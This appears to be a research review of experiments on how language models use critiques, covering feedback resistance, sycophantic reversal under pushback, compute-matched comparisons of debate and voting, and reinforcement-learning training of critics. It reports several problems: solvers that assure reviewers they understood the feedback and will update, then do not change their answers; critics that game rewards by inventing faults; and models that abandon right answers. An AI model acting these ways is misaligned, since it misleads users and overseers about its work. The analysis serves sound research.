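A weaker critic can sometimes help. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), criticism from a weaker model raised a stronger model's score from 71.67% to 75.00% in a test with thinking mode on, though poor critiques reduced the benefit. The stronger model wrote the revision, so it could ignore bad advice. In the experiments by Xiang and colleagues and by Zhang and Shrestha, the reviewer wrote the final answer, so a weak reviewer could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. That difference may explain the conflicting results, but the studies also used different models and tasks.

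## Experiments on whether models act on good criticism

Letting a generator ignore bad criticism also lets it ignore good criticism. To isolate this problem, experimenters give a model criticism that they know to be right, or nearly so, and check whether its next draft uses it.

### Criticism from a model that knows the answer

In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a solver model answers a question and a program compares its answer with the correct one. If the answer is wrong, GPT-4.1 mini writes feedback using the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, where the dataset has one, a worked solution. The solver then tries again, up to ten times. The feedback can explain the error, but a filter blanks out the correct answer. In the paper's example, a man with 58 golf balls loses 23 and then 2 more. The solver correctly calculates that 35 remain after the first loss,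 but then subtracts the 2 from 58. The feedback points to that step and includes the correction, which is to subtract the 2 from 35.

The solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, two Llama 4 models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks covered mathematics, general knowledge, science and multiplication. Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target, which was the accuracy a solver would reach if it used all the feedback. Even the best solvers ended 15% to 25% below the target on AIME and 3% to 8% below on GPQA.

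Jiang, Zhang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the errors that the two Claude versions still made on four of the tasks. Between 62.8% and 100% were cases of resistance, in which the solver failed to use clear and accurate feedback. The 100% figure is for AIME and is based on very few errors, because the test has only 30 problems. Most of the other errors came from poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of o4-mini's labels in a sample.

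The multiple-choice results are the strongest evidence that models fail to act on good criticism. Each question in MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge, has four options, so a solver could get every question right within three retries by avoiding its rejected answers. Instead, the solvers often repeated the same one or two options. For example, Llama 4 Scout answered "wheat" to a question about the history of farming. The feedback was vague about the history but made clear that this answer was wrong, and Scout answered "wheat" again.

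The experiments did not support several explanations for why models resist good criticism. Models were not noticeably more resistant on problems that needed more reasoning steps or on familiar topics, with familiarity measured by Wikipedia page views. Different models got stuck on different questions. Presenting the exchange as a conversation instead of a single prompt made little difference.

Confidence did predict resistance. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated the entropy of the groups:

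```
H = −Σ P(group) × log P(group)
```

H is 0 if all the answers agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly between two. Feedback fixed almost none of the wrong answers when H was low, but 40% to 80% of them when it was high. However, the solver produced these samples after reading the feedback. A solver that repeats the same wrong answer 50 times despite the feedback counts as confident, so part of the correlation is built into the measure.

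The solvers' assurances did not indicate progress. Over 95% of their replies included a claim to understand the feedback, and over 96% included a stated willingness to update, even when the next answer didn't change. Sampling 25 new answers and discarding any the solver had already tried raised scores, but not to the target.

### Criticism from an exact checker

GPT-4.1 mini's feedback was sometimes wrong or vague. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using writing tasks that ordinary code can check completely. Some required models to write an exact number of words and keep certain terms. Others required particular words, often in particular positions, or a set number of sentences with limits on their length or vocabulary. After each draft, the checker listed every remaining violation, including how many words to add or delete. Each of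 19 models attempted 480 tasks of each kind, with up to eight revisions.

Average success across the three kinds ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows the percentage of exact-length tasks that selected models had completed at each point.

| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 | 32.4 | 96.0 | 99.6 |
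| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 90.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 | 12.5 | 56.5 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 | 8.4 | 26.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 | 5.2 | 14.0 | 15.6 |

The best models can follow exact criticism almost always, but they need several rounds. Some weaker models hardly reacted. When the checker asked Qwen3 30B-A3B for anything from 10 words fewer to 20 words more, the model's median change was zero.

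When both models revised the same drafts by Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B reached the exact length in 84.6% of cases and Qwen in 15.8%, so the gaps didn't come from the first drafts. A second agent may therefore help more by taking over the revision than by writing the critique.

Depending on the kind of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs included a draft identical to an earlier one. Runs that had already repeated a draft by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later. Jiang, Liu and colleagues took some of these runs and deleted the earlier conversation, keeping only the task, the current draft and the latest report. Llama 3.1 8B then produced a new draft at the next step 42.2 percentage points more often, and GLM-4 9B 49.2 points more often. Their final success rates rose by only 10.8 and 5.0 points, so a fresh context can stop a generator from repeating itself without enabling it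 to carry out the correction. On other tasks, deleting the history sometimes made repetition more likely.

### Criticism that states the fix

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model add one fault to each of a set of good answers. One kind of fault was a missing crucial detail, such as the condition that limits a database deletion to inactive accounts. A large model, Gemini 3 Flash, and a small one, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the faulty answers with or without simulated user feedback on how to fix them. The large model fixed 95.6% of the faults with feedback and 86.3% without it. The small model fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it.

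Less specific feedback helped less. The next table gives the percentage of faults fixed. The small model's figures differ slightly from the paper's main results, and the two middle rows come from a smaller sample.

| What the feedback contained | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Something is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

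On feedback from real conversations, the large model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. These figures are less reliable because the model that judged whether each revision had addressed the feedback agreed only weakly with human annotators on the real feedback (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on the planted faults.

A judge model can also fail to prefer a revision that fixes a fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected planted faults that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only with feedback, then had the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the revisions made with and without feedback. It preferred the one with the fix in just 54.6% of cases. A loop that relies on such a judge to choose between drafts could discard a good correction.

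These findings are compatible, partly because the critiques left the generator different amounts of work. With the planted faults, the most detailed feedback included the fix, so the model only had to make the edit. The exact checker gave the size of the error, but the model still had to produce a text of the right length, which is hard for models that don't count words reliably. In *Feedback Friction*, the feedback didn't include the answer, so the solver had to find it, often after settling firmly on another. The studies also measured different things. The user-feedback study counts all faults, including those a model would have fixed anyway, while the resistance figures cover only errors that survived ten rounds. A high success rate in the first is therefore compatible with a high share of resistance in the second.

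An older experiment had suggested that models find it easier to act on criticism than to produce it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by the model PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. The best model, GPT-4, correctly identified the first mistake or reported that there was none only 52.9% of the time. Human annotators with no special expertise almost always agreed with one another.

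Tyen and colleagues then used the known locations of the mistakes to correct the solutions. A program cut each solution off just before the mistake, and PaLM 2 wrote a different next step and continued from there. This fixed 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made 0% to 11% of the right ones wrong. Cutting at a random step fixed only 5% to 22% and usually made more right answers wrong, so knowing the location helped. PaLM 2 received no critique in this experiment. The program removed the faulty step, so the model couldn't ignore the correction as the solvers in *Feedback Friction* did, but more than half of the wrong answers still stayed wrong.

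### Giving up a right answer

In the user-feedback study, just pointing out that something was wrong helped, but every answer in that study contained a fault. The same message can do harm when the answer is right. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are You Sure?* with the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models answered questions from seven classification tasks, and a simulated user then challenged each answer without giving evidence. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

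The wording had a large effect. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones, so its changes were not random. But because 88.4% of its initial answers were right, at those rates it would change about nine right answers in every 100 questions and only three or four wrong ones.

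Newer models still abandon right answers under pushback. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models changed 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers to wrong ones, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. If these rates (1 − CL and CS in the earlier recurrence) stayed constant, repeated pushback would reduce accuracy to about a quarter.

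A critic usually gives reasons, which can be more persuasive than bare doubt. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write coherent arguments for wrong options on MMLU, then showed these arguments to models that had just answered the same questions correctly. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama 3.1 8B 97.3%. All seven models ran with their reasoning modes off, so these rates may overstate the problem for reasoning models. When the researchers swapped arguments between models, differences between the challenged models explained 76.7% of the variation in these rates, while differences between the models that wrote the arguments explained only 12.0%. The choice of generator therefore seems to matter more than the choice of critic when a critique is wrong.

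Adding a note that the model had written the argument in an earlier session raised the average rate from 48.7% to 55.7%. A model may therefore trust a bad objection more if it appears to be its own, which is another reason to be careful with self-critique.

Llama 3.1 8B gave in to nearly every wrong argument, yet it had the best results of the 12 locally run models in the exact-checker experiment. Complying readily may help a model when the feedback is right and hurt it when the feedback is wrong. One model is weak evidence for this trade-off, but its results show why a test needs both correct and false criticism to measure whether a generator distinguishes between them.

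In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) make a similar objection to measuring only how often a model changes its answer. They tested 11 commercial models in about 760,000 replayed conversations and compared each conversation with a copy without the user's challenge. On moral questions with no certified right answer, the models that yielded most to a stated opposing opinion were not the ones that yielded most to a mild challenge that named no alternative. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often after an opposing opinion, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13.1 points after an opposing opinion and 21.7 after a mild challenge. Under pressure on arithmetic problems, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another gave up right answers without showing any work.

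### What a critique should contain

These results favour critiques that locate the fault, explain why it is a fault, and set a requirement that can be checked. The earlier critique of the function that finds the largest number in a list did the first two. A checkable requirement would be that the new version must return -1 for [-3, -1].

When criticism gives the location of an error, the generator doesn't have to find it, a task the models tested by Tyen and colleagues did badly. The generator can also more easily leave the correct parts of the answer alone. Giving the reason the answer is wrong shows what to change, and more specific feedback gave better results in the user-feedback study. In *Feedback Friction*, Llama 4 Maverick's final score on AIME was 26.7 points higher, at 73.3%, when it received explanations from GPT-4.1 mini than when it was only told that its answer was wrong.

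A plausible reason can also be wrong, as the arguments in *Who Flips?* were. A demand that can be checked gives some protection, because running the function on [-3, -1] before changing the code shows whether the complaint is true. Running it again afterwards shows whether the revision worked, so nobody has to rely on the generator's assurance that it has understood. Without such a check, a detailed critique may make a wrong objection more convincing.

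None of these experiments compared the three-part format with critiques that lacked one of the parts, so the recommendation combines separate results. By that recommendation, a critic that can't name a specific fault should accept the answer rather than ask the generator whether it is sure.

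## Comparisons with other methods at equal computing cost

A loop that writes a draft, then critiques and revises it twice, calls the model five times, yet most experiments compare its final answer with a single draft. Five calls could instead produce five independent answers, or the same amount of text could go into one longer attempt. If the loop beats a single draft, the improvement may come from the critique or from the extra computation alone. An experiment can only distinguish these explanations if it gives the other method equal resources.

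### What else five calls could buy

Suppose a task takes 100 tokens to state, each answer takes 300 and each critique 150. Leaving out the standing instructions, the loop uses:

| Call | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 100 | 300 |
| First critique | 400 | 150 |
| First revision | 550 | 300 |
| Second critique | 400 | 150 |
| Second revision | 550 | 300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,200 |

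An independent answer reads 100 tokens and writes 300. The loop is equivalent to five independent answers if we count calls, four if we count tokens written, and eight if we count all tokens. The experimenter must pick one of these measures before comparing methods at equal computing cost.

The standard way to use several independent answers is self-consistency, which samples them separately and returns the most common one. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, independently on every attempt, at least three of five answers will be correct 68.3% of the time. The careful critic in the earlier example, which preserves 95% of right answers and fixes a fifth of the wrong ones, does about as well as this vote, since it also started from 60% and reached 68.8% after two rounds. The vote does better than 68.3% if the wrong answers differ, and worse if the model tends to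 repeat the same mistake.

Mistakes that all samples share also limit what a larger vote can achieve. In Anchan and Sen's model, a vote with enough samples beats longer thinking only if these shared mistakes are rarer than the mistakes that longer thinking can't remove. If single attempts fail 30% of the time and half of those failures are shared, voting can't push the error rate below 15%. A long attempt whose error rate levels off at 10% would then be the better choice.

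In 2023, Huang and colleagues made an early comparison between multi-agent debate and voting over independent answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 answered all the GSM8K test problems, then read one another's answers and revised their own twice. Debate reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But a vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%, and a vote over three reached 82.5%. The six responses written during the debate therefore added only half a percentage point to what a vote over the first three would have given.

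### One agent against five designs

Tran and Kiela tested the other alternative, a single longer attempt. They used the reasoning models Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue, which require connecting several facts. They gave a single agent and five multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens, which excludes prompts and final answers.

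In the sequential design, a planner divides the question into steps, workers carry them out in order, and an aggregator writes the answer. The subtask design runs the workers in parallel. The roles design gives the whole question to two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic. In the ensemble, several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer. In the debate, two agents answer independently, each criticises the other's answer and writes an improved one, and a judge picks one of the results.

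These are the average percentages of correct answers over the four models and two question sets:

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
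| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Tran and Kiela conclude that the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with it at every budget except 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. With larger budgets, the single agent often used far fewer tokens than allowed. On MuSiQue with a 10,000-token limit, the DeepSeek model averaged 724 thinking tokens and scored 41.7% as a single agent, compared with 2,506 tokens and 36.0% in debate.

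Debate was the most consistently strong of the five designs, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue it beat the standard single agent at every budget. At 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. With Gemini, however, the budget did not reliably control how much the model thought. Google describes the limit as a guide, and at this setting the reported thinking tokens were 4,644 for debate and 1,526 for the single agent. When Tran and Kiela prompted the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering, its score rose to 45.5%. Much of debate's advantage may therefore have come from getting the model to think more.

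The same flaw affects the 100-token results. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4% in the sequential design and 36.8% as a single agent, but the sequential design used a reported 281 thinking tokens and the single agent only 84. The reported counts are also unreliable. On MuSiQue with a limit of 10,000 tokens, the reported average for a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent was 1,687 thinking tokens, but its displayed thinking contained only about 359.

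The debate was a rather weak test of criticism because the prompts required each debater to output only its final answer, so the critic had no reasoning to examine. The critic also had to output only the improved answer, so the judge had to compare two answers without the arguments behind them.

Tran and Kiela's tests with degraded contexts, in which the sequential design overtook the single agent under heavy corruption, are also narrower than they seem. The procedure damaged only the model's own reasoning, not the question. At the heaviest level, the sequential design led by only 2.5 points when words were replaced and 1.1 when they were masked, and it trailed by 1.4 when they were deleted. The messages between the sequential workers weren't damaged, which may explain why that design held up better. A long but undamaged conversation could affect a model quite differently.

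### A result in favour of several agents

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. The study tested Llama 3.1 70B, which has no reasoning training, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. One step-by-step answer per question gave 64.3% accuracy. Voting did best with ten samples, at 68.7%, and debate did best with four agents and two rounds, at 70.0%.

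The highest score, 71.4%, came from mixture-of-agents. Several model calls, known as proposers, first answer the question independently. In the next layer, each proposer receives all the answers from the previous layer and combines them into a new one. After the last proposer layer, a single aggregator writes the final answer. The best version had four layers, with five proposers in each of the first three and the aggregator in the fourth, and used the same model for all 16 calls. Debaters keep the earlier rounds in their context, but a proposer receives only the previous layer's answers, so its context doesn't grow as layers are added.

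Self-refinement scored below the single step-by-step answer at every setting, even though it used more computing. In the feedback step, the model had to suggest a concrete change that would clearly improve the answer, and it had no option to approve an answer that was already right. This may have lowered the scores, since models often abandon right answers when prompted to find fault.

The advantage over voting is less certain. With 1,000 questions, each score has a 95% interval of about three points either way, and the debate's lead over the vote was only 1.3 points. The mixture's lead was 2.7 points, but it used about 20 times as much computation as a single answer, roughly twice as much as the ten-sample vote. Wunderlich and colleagues still consider the comparison fair because the vote had stopped improving by ten samples. They also point to similar patterns on a second benchmark and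 with a smaller model.

They then replaced some of the 70-billion-parameter models with 8-billion-parameter ones. Using a small aggregator lowered the score from 71.4% to 69.6%, while using small proposers lowered it to 52.9%. The result suggests that a strong reviewer can't make up for poor drafts, at least in a single call, although the test used an aggregator rather than a critic.

### Why the two studies disagree

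The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) put both on one scale as part of an audit of nine papers. On average, multi-agent systems scored 0.7 points lower than their single-agent rivals in Tran and Kiela's study and 2.0 points higher in Wunderlich and colleagues', the only positive average among the nine. In 53 of the 123 cases where a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer, it was no longer ahead when compared with a set of sampled answers. However, six of the nine papers were sceptical audits, so these counts don't represent the whole literature.

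The two studies also used different baselines. Tran and Kiela compared several agents with a reasoning model that could use more computation by thinking longer. Wunderlich and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, which has no such mode, so they compared several agents mainly with voting. A question that depends on a chain of facts may favour one unbroken line of reasoning, while multiple-choice questions make it easy to compare and combine separate attempts. Both results could therefore be correct for the models and tasks tested.

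The cost measure matters as well. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, with a prompt of c tokens and answers of ℓ tokens. They write KT answers, and in every round after the first, each agent also reads the K − 1 answers of the others. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi divides the total by the cost of one independent answer, c + ℓ:

```
equivalent answers = K × T + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × ℓ / (c + ℓ)
```

With the token counts from the first example, ℓ / (c + ℓ) is 300/400, or 0.75. The best debate in Wunderlich and colleagues' tests, with four agents and two rounds, then uses as many tokens as 8 + 12 × 0.75 = 17 independent answers. But Wunderlich and colleagues measured compute by estimated running time. A model can process the text it reads in parallel, but it writes one token at a time. Their formulas and hardware figures imply that writing a token takes about 12 times as long as reading one, so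 the same debate takes only about as long as nine independent answers. Methods that make models read a lot therefore appear to need much less compute when it is measured by running time.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions and counted every token. Debate among five copies for three rounds scored 56.7%, while a vote over 16 samples scored 58.1% with fewer tokens, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A two-layer mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens, a statistically significant difference. Wunderlich and colleagues used the same benchmark, so the token count probably explains part of the contrast with their results, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also used a smaller model and a mixture with fewer layers.

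A placebo version of the debate replaced each message from another agent with a text about a different question. It scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points below the real debate, so the content of the other agents' messages contributed little. Agreement after a debate is also a poor sign that an answer is right, because all five agents ended the real debate agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

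Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three conditions under which communication can improve on voting: the agents have different information, an outside check filters their changes, or different models make different mistakes. Self-critique without tools meets none of them. Meeting one isn't always enough. In a test that divided the clues to a puzzle among five agents, debate scored 18.2% and voting 7.7%. Guessing would have scored 25%, and a single agent with all the clues scored 92.5%.

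### The better design can depend on the model

In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys et al., 2026), models write programs and prove them correct, and the proof checker Lean verifies the proofs. In one design, a single agent writes an attempt, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. The other design splits the proof into subgoals and gives each to a separate agent. An agent that considers its subgoal unprovable can request a change to the program, which is the closest this system comes to critique. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two benchmarks.

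| Model | Verina, single agent | Verina, subgoals | Clever-Loom, single agent | Clever-Loom, subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.6 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6 | 57.7 | 32.8 | 34.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 59.6 | 41.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.1 | 66.7 | 62.1 | 57.8 |

The subgoal design, which divides the work among several agents, did better than the single-agent design with Gemini but worse with the other three models, even though it had a higher turn limit. It allowed 128 agents up to eight turns each, or 1,024 turns in all, while the single-agent design allowed 16 attempts of up to 32 turns, or 512. Both designs received Lean's feedback, so the comparison is about how to divide the work and doesn't show what a critic would add.

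### Critique loops against a vote

Few studies that compare methods at equal compute include a generator and a critic. The most direct test is *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026). Mirzaei tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each on 150 problems from GSM8K and 150 from MATH. Self-Refine ran for three rounds of critique and revision, which took seven calls. Mirzaei counted every token the loop generated, including the critiques, and compared the loop with a vote over answers generated with the same total number of tokens.

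| Model size and test | Single answer | Self-Refine | Vote at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0 | 72.0 | 78.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH | 47.3 | 47.3 | 53.6 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| 3B, MATH | 61.3 | 58.7 | 63.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.7 | 92.3 |
| 7B, MATH | 66.7 | 66.7 | 73.0 |

In five of the six settings, Self-Refine scored the same as a single answer despite using several times as many tokens, while the vote gained 3.6 to 6.3 points with the same number of tokens as Self-Refine. The gap between Self-Refine and the vote was statistically significant in three settings. A limit of 1,024 tokens per call may have exaggerated the gap on MATH, because a vote can still be correct when a few answers are cut off. When Mirzaei kept only the MATH problems on which every method had produced a readable answer, the gap for the 7B model shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no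 longer significant.

Mirzaei also tested the model's judgement separately from revision. The model wrote eight answers and picked the best, and Mirzaei compared its choice with the most common answer among the eight. On MATH, the most common answer was more accurate by 17.3 points with the 3B model, but by only 1.3 points with the 7B model. The 7B model usually chose the most common answer. When it chose a different one on MATH and exactly one of the two was right, the model's choice was right only a third of the time.

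Reflexion can look efficient simply because its loop never runs. The 1.5B model marked its first answer correct on all 300 problems, so it never reflected, and its score was that of a single attempt, which uses little compute. When Mirzaei forced the loop to run, Reflexion scored 4.2 to 10.1 points below the vote across the six settings.

These were small models solving problems with a single correct answer, which suits voting especially well. Voting can't choose among essays because no two are identical, so the realistic alternative to a critique may be to pick one of several drafts. Mirzaei expects self-critique to compare better on essays. For programs, a fair comparison would let the competing method generate several versions and run the critic's tests on all of them.

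A critic with different weights has done better in at least one comparison. In *Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a supervisor model criticised another model's reasoning step by step. The loop beat a vote over five answers by 5.0 points on GPQA and 8.3 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On all three benchmarks, it also beat a version in which the same supervisor commented only on the outcome, which is further evidence for specific criticism. But the reported scores are for the best number of rounds, which was four on both GPQA and LiveCodeBench. If each round had one critique and one revision, the loop used nine model calls, while the vote used five. The vote also didn't use the supervisor, so part of the gain may come from the supervisor's own ability.

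When the generator is an agent that works for many steps, its revisions can cost more than the reviews. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports results on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line. One review by one critic gave 62.7% at $0.47 per attempt. Four critics reviewing at once gave 65.8% at $0.62, and four successive rounds with one critic gave 66.1% at $0.77. The critics cost about $0.14 in both four-review setups. The successive rounds cost $0.15 more because the agent had to resume work after each one instead of receiving all the comments together.

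## Experiments that train the generator and the critic

In Mirzaei's comparison, small models gained almost nothing from criticising their own answers, but that loop used only prompts. Since 2024, several groups have instead changed the models' weights, usually by reinforcement learning. In this training, the model writes several outputs for the same input, and a program gives each one a score, called the reward. An update to the weights then makes the outputs that scored above average more likely.

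### What to reward

An answer to a mathematics problem is easy to score if the correct answer is known, but there is no correct text to compare a critique with. One option is to reward the critic for a correct verdict, such as rejecting a wrong draft. Another is to have a generator revise the draft using the critique, and reward the critic if the revised answer is right.

If the critic is rewarded only for correct verdicts, it can invent faults and still earn the reward. Take the earlier function that looks for the largest number in a list and wrongly starts from 0. The critic might correctly write that the function fails when every number is negative, or falsely write that it crashes on a list with one element. Both critiques end with the verdict REVISE, which is correct because the function is faulty, so both get the full reward and training doesn't favor the accurate one. A reward based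 on whether the revised function passes its tests does favor the accurate critique, which is much more likely to lead to a working function. But this reward is noisier, because the generator may ignore good advice or find the bug without help.

In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to score single responses that used software tools. The critic learned another shortcut, imitating the spread of scores in the training data, and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers then showed it two responses instead and rewarded it for picking the better one.

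### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *DeepSeekMath-V2* by training a second check on the critic's reasons. Their model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes and checks mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Many proof problems have no final answer to check, and bad reasoning can lead to a right answer, so the reward has to depend on the proof itself.

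The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. The verifier's reward was

```
format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)
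```

where format is 1 if the output has the required layout and 0 otherwise. If the expert's score is 0, a verifier that also gives 0 earns 1, and one that gives 0.5 earns half. Nothing in this formula depends on the listed faults, so the verifier could earn full marks on a flawed proof while reporting errors that didn't exist.

To close this gap, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on mathematicians' scores of the verifier's written analyses. The meta-verifier checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the verifier's score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score with invented reasons no longer earns a high reward. On proofs held back from training, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, both quality figures came from the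 meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from it, so ratings by mathematicians would be stronger evidence.

The verifier's scores then served as the reward for training a generator. At first, when the generator had to write a proof and assess it in the same output, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. It could still repair a proof when given the verifier's comments on the problem.

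Shao and colleagues therefore added a reward for honest self-assessment. The generator writes a proof followed by an analysis and a score in the verifier's format, and earns

```
format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment reward)
```

The proof score comes from the verifier. The self-assessment reward is 1 minus the gap between the generator's score and the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verification rating. If that rating is perfect, the formula gives these rewards:

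| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

For a given proof, the generator receives the highest reward when its assessment of the proof matches the verifier's. It can receive a higher reward by improving the proof itself, finding and fixing the flaw before it finishes.

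As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new examples. The system labelled these itself by writing many analyses of each proof and running several meta-verification checks on every analysis that reported a fault. Each proof received the lowest score supported by enough confirmed analyses, or 1 if the checks confirmed no fault. This procedure replaced the mathematicians entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement. However, if every analysis misses the same error, the flawed proof gets a 1 and the next verifier is trained to accept it.

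The final model serves as both generator and critic, and it can be run in two ways. In the simpler one, it writes a proof with a self-assessment, then receives its own output and tries again, until it gives its proof a score of 1 or has made eight attempts. On 31 problems from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), proofs improved as the limit rose from one attempt to eight. When the model picked the best of 32 final proofs by its own scores, the chosen proofs were clearly better than average. DeepSeek's own verifier was again the judge in this test.

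The other procedure is a large search. The model first writes 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each, which takes 4,160 calls. It then keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring analyses that report faults. The model writes one revised proof from each of the 512 pairs and adds it to the pool. The search stops after 16 rounds, or earlier if a proof passes all 64 of its analyses.

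Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad it solved four of six problems and earned partial credit on a fifth. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks. When the model did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real gap in its analysis.

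Those grades are good evidence that the whole system works, but they don't show how much the critique contributes. Shao and colleagues don't report a search that uses the same computation without analyses, and a pipeline that relied on prompts alone also reached gold level at IMO 2025. The finding about the generator's self-assessment is more relevant to two-agent loops. The generator accepted its own flawed proofs and needed a separate verifier at first, but training then gave it much of the verifier's skill.

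### Rewarding revisions that succeed

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained CTRL, a critic for programming. The generator and critic both started as Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, and only the critic's weights changed. In the first stage, the original model wrote critiques with access to the test results, and the critic learned to produce similar critiques without seeing those results. In the second stage, the critic wrote several critiques of the same program, and the generator revised the program once for each. A critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 if it didn't. The critic learned nothing from programs whose critiques all led to the same outcome.

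The generator's first drafts solved 7.88% of CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. The next table compares critics, none of which could run the code. "Fixed" and "spoiled" are percentages of all problems after one round.

| Critic | Score after one round | Fixed | Spoiled | Score after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 | 9.21 |
| GPT-4o | 10.67 | 4.85 | 2.06 | 12.48 |
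| CTRL, first stage only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 | not reported |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 | 16.24 |

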